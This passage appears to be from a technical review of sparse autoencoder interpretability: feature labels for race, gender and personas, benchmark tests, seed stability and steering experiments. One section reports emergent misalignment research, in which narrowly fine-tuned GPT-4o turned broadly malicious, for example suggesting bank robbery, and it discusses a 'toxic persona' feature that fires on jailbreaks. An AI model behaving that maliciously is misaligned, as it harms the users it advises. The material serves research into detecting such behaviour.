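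The feature's accuracy as a predictor of race doesn't show whether it relies on explicit mentions of race or on associations. Its AUROC is 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. AUROC here is the probability that the feature activates more on a random Black patient's summary than on a random white patient's, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. If half of the patients were Black and every explicit mention of race concerned a Black patient, a feature that fired only on these mentions would reach 0.54, and the rest of the actual score would have to come from other clues. But if only one patient in ten were Black, the same feature could reach about 0.7 without using any associations.

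Ahsan and Wallace also steered the models with the feature. They gave the models accounts of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the race feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models described the patient as Black in 100% and 78% of their answers, but their explanations never mentioned race. Steering with features for white patients changed the share of "yes" answers by only −1 and 9 points.

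This is strong evidence that the feature affects the models' judgement of patients, but the figures need some caution. The researchers chose the steering strengths partly because they produced many "yes" answers. The features for white patients came from later layers, since the candidates in the middle layers fired on "white" in any sense, including "white blood cell". The experiment also can't show whether the models infer violence from race, because if the feature's direction represents gunshot wounds and arrests as well as race, adding it puts violence into the patient's description directly.

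Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and counted how often that patient was Black:

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

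Removing race features hardly worked on more realistic tasks. The models had to judge from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition such as fibroids or hypertension, or decide whether to offer pain medication. Each patient case came in two versions that differed in the patient's stated race and, in the pain cases, could also differ in name. In all five combinations of task and model, the preference for "yes" over "no" differed significantly between the versions. The researchers then removed every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The difference fell from 0.51 to about 0.46 logits for fibroids and from 0.18 to about 0.15 logits for hypertension, and didn't change in the other three combinations. Removing race features from five layers at once was no more effective, while an instruction not to make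 assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five combinations.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed and more entangled with clinical concepts in complex tasks. The tasks also differ in what the model has to write. To invent a patient, the model must write down a race, which a feature for the words "African-American" can affect directly. In the realistic tasks, the race is already in the text, and the model only answers yes or no.

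The evidence on race therefore suggests that the main feature mixes the category with its associations, and that the models also carry information about race outside the features labelled for it. A better label for the main feature might be "African-American ethnicity and things associated with it in text". Anyone using it to find passages about Black patients would need to check its specificity on their own documents.

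### Separating gender from profession

The *SAEBench* benchmark includes a test of whether a dictionary keeps a category apart from what often accompanies it. Karvonen and colleagues call it *spurious correlation removal*. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two professions apart, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
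2. Find the dictionary features that contribute most to a second classifier, which predicts gender.
3. Set a fixed number of these features to zero.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

If a few features contain all the information about gender and none about profession, removing them should leave a good classifier of professions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

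$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set before the removal, $A_{\text{removed}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 70%, 75% and 95%, the score is (75 − 70)/(95 − 70) = 5/25, or 0.2.

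Removing a concept completely is a harder test than steering because it requires finding every feature that carries the concept, whereas changing one important feature can be enough to alter a model's output.

For a public dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin reports an average score of 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500 removed. The average also includes product reviews, where sentiment takes the place of gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that most types of SAE scored lower as the dictionary grew, even across different numbers of removed features, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The lower scores would fit a dictionary that splits gender into narrower features as it grows, such as one for female nurses and another for female professors.

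The low scores are weak evidence, however, because this is one of the two measures that Chanin advises against using. On artificial data, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores when the test removed many features. High scores would also be weak evidence. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* criticises the method that this test automates, arguing that the biographies are too simple a task because features for specific tokens are enough to remove the bias. Features for words such as "she" and "her" could therefore pass the test even if none of them represented gender when the text doesn't state it.

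These results fit several gender features, some probably tied to particular words, better than one standalone gender feature. A standalone feature is still possible, since it could have been among the features removed while others repeated its information.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

The other relevant test, RAVEL, measures whether one can change a single fact about a person or place without changing the others. It covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the gender, field and country of birth of Nobel Prize winners. In one example, the aim is to make a model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

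Karvonen and colleagues compute the features active on "Paris" and on "Tokyo". They use training to choose which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then let the model continue with the altered activations. The final score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

The dictionary that scored 0.17 and 0.35 on the gender test scored 0.71 on RAVEL, according to Chanin. Its score for making the intended changes was 0.68, which implies about 0.74 for leaving other attributes unchanged. A method that learns its own directions from labelled examples, without an SAE, reached 0.87. Chanin also found that RAVEL's results were much more consistent across random seeds than the gender test's.

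This dictionary's features thus separate attributes fairly well when labelled examples are used to select them. But the selection can include any number of features, so the score doesn't show that a single feature represents gender or nationality. The score also averages over all attributes, so it doesn't show how well the dictionary separates gender specifically.

### The toxic persona feature

Models can also represent a *persona*, a character with a consistent manner and set of values. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found features for several personas. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can unexpectedly make a model malicious in unrelated areas too. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance,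 for instance, it suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find the cause, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

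The most powerful feature was number 10 in the ranking, called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it fires most on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations, it fires strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Its promoted tokens include "killing", "attackers" and "assault", but also "allot" and "/car".

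Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten features encode properties of long passages and fire on individual tokens that have no obvious connection to the concept. The toxic persona feature is therefore unlikely to be a word detector like the feature that fires on "coff".

Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Its effects differed from those of the other features. For example, it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Among the models tested, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The increase was already visible when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the model gave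 no misaligned answers to the test questions.

Wang and colleagues selected the feature for its effect on misalignment, so a strong effect is expected. The range of topics involved is more informative. The feature became more active after training on topics as different as code, health and law, and it affected answers to questions about money, politics and boredom. This suggests a standalone feature rather than one tied to a particular situation. However, the feature's ability to separate misaligned models from aligned ones does not show that it can separate texts with a toxic character from texts without one.

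It is also unclear whether the feature represents a type of character or a toxic way of speaking. Six of the other nine features relate at least loosely to sarcasm, and the other three relate to fiction or first-person narration. A text in which a villain politely orders dinner would help distinguish the two, because only a feature for the character should fire on it.

### Persona features in open models

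Outside researchers cannot examine GPT-4o's activations, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on harmful examples amplified features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models' rates of such answers back nearly to their original levels.

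Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web documents from a public training collection for texts connected with these features. They repeatedly found stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful acts. This supports OpenAI's explanation that models learn such personas from ordinary text and that later training only amplifies them. It does not show whether the features respond to the villains or to the kind of story in which villains appear.

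*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity with a group of directions instead of one SAE feature. The study extracts these directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of random directions. It also includes a test meant to separate persona from style. According to its review of earlier research, studies of activations had found the two entangled. An entry labelled "persona" may therefore describe a tone that several characters share. A reader can check this by giving the same character lines in different tones.

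## Dictionaries from random models and repeated training runs

A feature's label can score well even if the model never learned the concept it names. A feature that looks meaningful in one dictionary may be missing from another for the same model. To check for these problems, researchers have trained SAEs on models with random weights, retrained the same SAE from a different starting point, and compared SAE features with simple classifiers.

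### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Every language model starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. A model with random weights still turns text into activations, so one can train an SAE on it, label the features and score the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions:

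- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar random model that keeps the trained vectors for tokens
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

Their SAEs had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a Llama model label each one. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the label to predict whether the feature fires on those tokens.

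In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The two versions often had similar reconstruction measures too. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network still starts from the same vector each time a given word occurs, so an SAE can find a readable feature for that word. In one of the random models, a feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label wrongly describes it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

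The trained and random models did differ in how many words a typical feature fires on. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which here describes how widely a feature's activation spreads over the tokens in its top-activating examples. Unlike the entropy Shu and colleagues used for effects on emotion words, it isn't scaled to a maximum of 1. A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it tended to be lower in the random models and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different words and still had labels with high scores.

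A high label score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues' result doesn't show that trained models' features are meaningless, and they don't claim it does. It mostly casts doubt on features that fire on one or two words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, fires on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on images of it, which would be very hard to explain in a random model.

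### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but made parts of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. With a *frozen decoder*, every feature keeps its random starting direction. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, a feature's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs match a feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the threshold and the decoder.

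The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active on each token. The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept, where guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the score on RAVEL, the test that changes one fact about a person or place and checks that others stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL |
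|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for classification and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But the two restricted scores come from different SAEs, and neither did well on both tests. An appendix compares the SAEs across three layers in two models. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for single-feature accuracy and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

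The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still gain a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is also free to learn when each feature should fire. Labels describe when a feature fires, so it isn't surprising that labels for this SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Freezing the encoder gives a stricter test of labels, and only about 30% of the features in that SAE scored above 0.7 (chance is 0.5).

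On RAVEL, an SAE whose directions stayed close to random ones scored about as well as the public dictionary that had seemed to separate attributes fairly well. A high RAVEL score can show that a dictionary is useful for editing facts, but it isn't good evidence that the dictionary contains the directions the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. This was a hard test because about 20 features were active at a time in only 100 dimensions, which is five dimensions per active feature, compared with about 14 in the Gemma experiment. Still, it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features.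 They present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

### Training the same dictionary twice

SAEs also start with random weights, which depend on a number called the *random seed*. If an SAE recovered a fixed list of features from the model, a new seed might change the order of the features but would not change which features it found. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

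They paired the features of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

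Paulo and Belrose matched features between dictionaries twice, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

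Some unmatched features were readable. Features that appeared in more runs tended to have better label scores, but many that appeared in fewer runs also scored well. One unmatched feature is labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example to show that a single run can miss a readable feature, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

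Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. If a feature appears in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for two neighbouring layers, the shared seed may be part of the reason, so the match is weaker evidence than one between two independent runs.

### Which features come back

With only two runs, one can't tell a feature that usually recurs from one that recurred by luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature *stable* if this share was at least 95% and *unstable* if it was at most 5%. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of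 the runs.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

These figures are more reassuring than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, and that larger dictionaries shared fewer features.

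Unstable features matter less to the model. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the model's predictions. Labels of unstable features were also more likely to mention parts of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels of stable features. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using the labels alone.

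A second training run can also reveal features that come from a random model, and it provides information that label scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although some labels still scored highly.

A stable feature can still have the wrong label. If a feature fires on "coff", finding it in every run doesn't show that it represents coffee. The sparsity penalty also favours absorption and combined features regardless of the seed, so a "starts with S" feature could have the same gaps every time. A second run helps rule out accidents of the starting weights, but not systematic errors in the training method.

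### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are across runs, and that high consistency is achievable. They pair the features of two dictionaries as Paulo and Belrose do, but then average the similarity over all pairs. They report an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model.

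An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features recurred. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40% had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of the features would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect consistency. If each activation vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and no two different combinations of $k$ features give the same sum, then enough varied data determine the features up to their order and scale. On artificial data that fit these assumptions, with 16 features in eight dimensions, the features of TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The researchers gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of features and the correct $k$, but nobody knows these values for a real model. Real SAEs also leave part of the activations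 unexplained, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

More training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features remained unstable. They had more success combining runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on *SAEBench*, but the method requires training several SAEs to get one dictionary. They also review other approaches, such as tying features to typical data points, training on text that the model wrote itself and giving the features a fixed order.

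### Different features for the same space

Defenders of SAEs can reply that two different dictionaries may both be right. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect this when a concept forms a range, such as temperature. One training run might produce two features, one for temperatures below 10 degrees and one for those above, while another run divides the range at 20 degrees. The features differ, but both dictionaries cover all temperatures.

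Matching can be badly misleading here. Suppose a concept takes up a flat plane, and a dictionary covers it with three features that point 120 degrees apart. Three is the fewest features that can reach every point on the plane, because activations can't be negative. A second run might produce the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Each feature would then have a similarity of 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) with its closest counterparts, which is below the threshold of 0.7. The two dictionaries would have no matching features, although each can reconstruct every point on the plane.

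Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run lay mostly in a limited part of the activation space, and those from other runs lay in much the same part. They also built artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 features recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but they point out that it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

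*Subspace-aware* methods try to avoid the problem by treating a group of directions as one unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that ordinary SAE training favours adding more directions within a subspace over using a minimal set. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) still found variation between runs when it tested a grouping method on artificial data made from known shapes. Across ten seeds, a single group almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori (doughnut shapes), but the recovery of other shapes varied.

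If Bhalla and colleagues are right, a dictionary can be unstable without having failed. An unstable entry would then be best read as one of several possible ways to divide up a concept, not as evidence that the model itself has a separate unit for, say, temperatures below 10 degrees.

### SAE features against simple classifiers

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help detect those concepts, especially when labelled examples are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B and took its activations on the last token of each text.

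For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the features, typically 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

Comparing the best of many SAEs with one fixed alternative could have unfairly favoured SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by picking the one that did best on a validation set, and then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the SAE methods added. With the SAE methods added, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding options can lower performance because the method that does best on the validation set isn't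 always best on new data.

They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | Test | Result for SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Unfamiliar data | Eight tasks with changes such as another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

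One of the tasks with unfamiliar data was detecting the phrase "living room". The eight features chosen for it included one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another labelled as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Using only the living room feature raised the AUROC on the unfamiliar data by 0.024. So irrelevant features caused part of the problem, and removing them also helped on another of the three tasks where the researchers tried this.

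The results had looked better at first. Kantamneni and Engels originally titled a forum post on this work *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* They later added a note that stronger standard methods had removed the advantage of SAE features. These features had also seemed promising for concepts spread over several tokens, but a logistic regression that learns which tokens to attend to removed most of that advantage.

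Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes on prompts that differed from the training data. According to a reader's notes on their post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, these prompts were new jailbreaks. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, although the team had expected a classifier based on a few readable features to pick up fewer accidental patterns. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

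These comparisons are good evidence against using an SAE to detect a known concept when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence that individual feature labels are wrong. A linear probe can be fitted to the examples in any direction, while an SAE feature's direction is fixed and was not trained for the task. A "harmful intent" feature could therefore match its label fairly well and still detect harmful intent less accurately than a probe.

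### Discovery and detection

Detection may also be the wrong test of a dictionary. Researchers have to know which concept they are looking for to train a classifier, but they can find concepts in a dictionary that they hadn't considered. In the discussion of the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, one participant argues that the negative results don't matter much to someone who only wanted to use SAEs for discovery. The post says that pursuing a more ambitious vision of SAEs is still reasonable, but warns against concluding that current SAEs are great.

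The toxic persona feature is a good example of discovery, because Wang and colleagues didn't have to guess beforehand that a persona was involved. A linear probe could have tested for a toxic persona only after someone had thought of it.

Another possible reply is that SAEs capture the model's own categories, which may differ from the ones people want to detect. A dictionary could then describe the model accurately and still do badly on tasks that people devise. But this reply makes it harder to test whether a dictionary is accurate, since poor detection would never count against it. The participant who raises this possibility concedes that it would make SAEs much less useful in practice, and would like to see tasks that depend on understanding how a model reaches its answers, because success on them would be evidence that the discoveries are real.

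A researcher using a dictionary for discovery can tolerate some wrong labels, because they can check each promising feature afterwards, for example by collecting new examples of the concept and training a probe on them. Missing features are a bigger problem, because the researcher won't know what to check. When about a third of the features in a dictionary appear in none of eight other runs, a researcher who searches only that dictionary will probably miss some readable features that another run would have produced.

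## Features whose labels do not predict their effects

An *activation-based* label describes the texts a feature is active on, and an *effect-based* label describes what the feature does to the model's output. Most dictionaries offer only activation-based labels, which can mislead readers who assume they also describe effects. For example, one feature fires on "coff" in "coffins" but makes a model write about coffee.

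### Why activation and effect can differ

A feature's encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and its decoder vector determines what the feature contributes, so the two can point in different directions. Suppose a model represents grief by the direction (1, 0) and funerals by the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). The decoder vector must be (1, 0) to reconstruct grief. If the encoder used the same vector, a funeral without grief would activate the grief feature at 0.6. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) avoids this error because it gives 1 for grief and 0 for funerals. It is about 37 degrees from the decoder vector, although both belong to the same feature.

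Language models predict the next token, so a feature can be useful because of what tends to follow the text it responds to. A feature that fires on "Happy" at the top of a greeting card should promote "birthday". A label based on the texts that activate this feature would differ from one based on the tokens it promotes, though both would be correct.

A feature's effect also depends on later layers, which process its contribution together with everything else in the residual stream. The same contribution can therefore make one word more likely in one prompt and a different word more likely in another.

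### A grid of steering tests

Researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature at one strength and judging whether the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this fills in only one cell of a larger table, which they call a *steering grid*. Its columns are steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Its rows are steering with one feature, with several features together, and with a random direction that changes the residual stream by the same amount. They applied the grid to small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Most tests used three questions about the model's interests and three unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

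The clearest example is feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B. Its label describes disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. If the label predicted the feature's effect, subtracting the feature should just remove the disclaimers. The table shows the results for 36 answers at each strength.

| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers written as "we" |
|---|---|---|
| −400 (repetitive text) | 2.8% | 100% |
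| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| +400 (repetitive text) | 55.6% | 0% |

At −200, the model began to speak as "we". When asked to pick a subject it enjoyed thinking about, it answered, "we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was otherwise normal, and its vocabulary was almost as varied as without steering. A reader would not expect this collective voice from the label.

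At a strength of −200, every answer used "we" and 61% still contained a disclaimer, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's description of the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer is too strong. An SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero, so subtracting more of the feature than is present puts the model in a state that the feature never represents. If a strength of −200 does this, the activation-based label gives no basis for predicting the result.

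A similar feature in Qwen, number 26221, avoids this problem because its effect appears when it is turned up. Its label is also "AI self-disclaimer", but steering it at +500 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%. The model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This example has a different weakness, since only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of repetitive phrasing, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

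The original label for this feature may also have been poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of the feature's top-activating texts, without the label, to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Both runs described introspective self-reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. A contemplative voice is much less surprising under that description, so a better reading of the texts would have removed part of the mismatch between label and effect.

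### How many features switch

To look for more cases, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with each of the 50 features that best distinguished its typical answers to introspective questions. They generated 12,000 texts across five steering strengths. They counted a feature as a switch if the vocabulary typical of its activating texts became much rarer while the output stayed coherent. The output changed steadily or hardly at all for 38 features and broke down for 11. The remaining feature met the criterion, but its output was words repeated between commas, so they counted none of the 50 as switches.

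This doesn't show that such features are rare. The criterion could not have detected feature 26221, whose typical vocabulary became more common when the feature was turned up. At the strengths that changed Qwen's style, the variety of its vocabulary had also fallen by more than half. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore give no estimate of how common the problem is, and their evidence for it is one clean case and one partial one.

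Their screening reveals a weakness in other steering studies. Standard checks for broken text look for very short outputs or for a word or character repeated many times in a row. These checks missed some texts whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Researchers who rely on them may mistake damage for an effect of the feature.

### Removing several features at once

The row for joint steering shows another way labels can be incomplete. Three Qwen features have labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left the recipe intact. Subtracting all three sometimes made the model produce a recipe outline with invented codes in place of the content, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

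Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the residual stream by about the same amount. Five other sets of three features, chosen to be active on the practical tasks, damaged the output in other ways but produced no such codes in 360 texts. The three features seem to contribute something to ordinary writing that their labels don't describe.

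It is less certain that this contribution appears only when all three are removed. Subtracting one of them at double strength distorts the residual stream about as much. This produced codes in 1 of 90 texts, but the confidence intervals for the two results overlap slightly. In Llama, turning down one feature did about as much damage as turning down three when the changes were the same size.

### Descriptions based on weights

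We can also read a feature's role from the model's weights, without collecting any texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find the tokens that should activate a feature by comparing its encoder vector with the vectors of input tokens. For the feature's effect on the output, they use the tokens it promotes.

They also measure how a feature affects the next attention layer. An attention layer computes a *query* and a *key* for each token, and a token takes most of its information from tokens whose keys match its query. A feature can change either one, so it may have a precise role in moving information through the model without making any recognisable word more likely.

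Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By this standard, on average 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic on the output side.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Each of the three cutoffs is the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test. If the tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all three, and if the same features passed every test, 50% would. A result of around a quarter is therefore unsurprising. Requiring similar spelling also favours features for variants of one word, so a feature for unspoken sadness that promotes "tears" and "silence" could fail.

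In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with coherent promoted tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. The share with coherent input tokens starts high and is negligible after the first third of the model. An early Llama feature may therefore have an accurate label based on its activations even though the tokens it promotes are meaningless. Gemma doesn't show this division between early and late layers, probably because it uses the same token vectors for input and output.

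Liu and Deng checked their predictions by removing features. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. Features identified as important for attention passed a similar test about as often. But some non-semantic features have no role in attention, and a feature can be both semantic and important for attention, so the study doesn't divide the dictionary into concepts and functions.

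### The shape of a feature's effects

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a distinction between two kinds of feature. *Value-like* features are tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features support an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt contains.

To compare a feature's effects across prompts, they removed it from each of up to 64 prompts on which it was active and recorded the change in all the logits, $\Delta_i$. They then calculated the average similarity between these changes:

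$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k).$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts. $C$ is 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect, apart from its size. For a copying feature, removal might make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another. These changes have little in common, so $C$ is low even though the feature has the same function in both prompts. When $C$ was low, Hoang and colleagues also tested whether the effects varied within a small number of directions.

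The study covered one layer of Gemma 2 2B and three types of dictionary. The value-like features came only from edits to a city's country in RAVEL, the fact-editing test. The pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of the prompts in one of four tasks, such as copying from random word sequences or applying rules about made-up words. The table includes only value-like features with enough data to classify them.

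| Features | Number | One consistent direction | A few directions | No clear pattern | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 | 12 |
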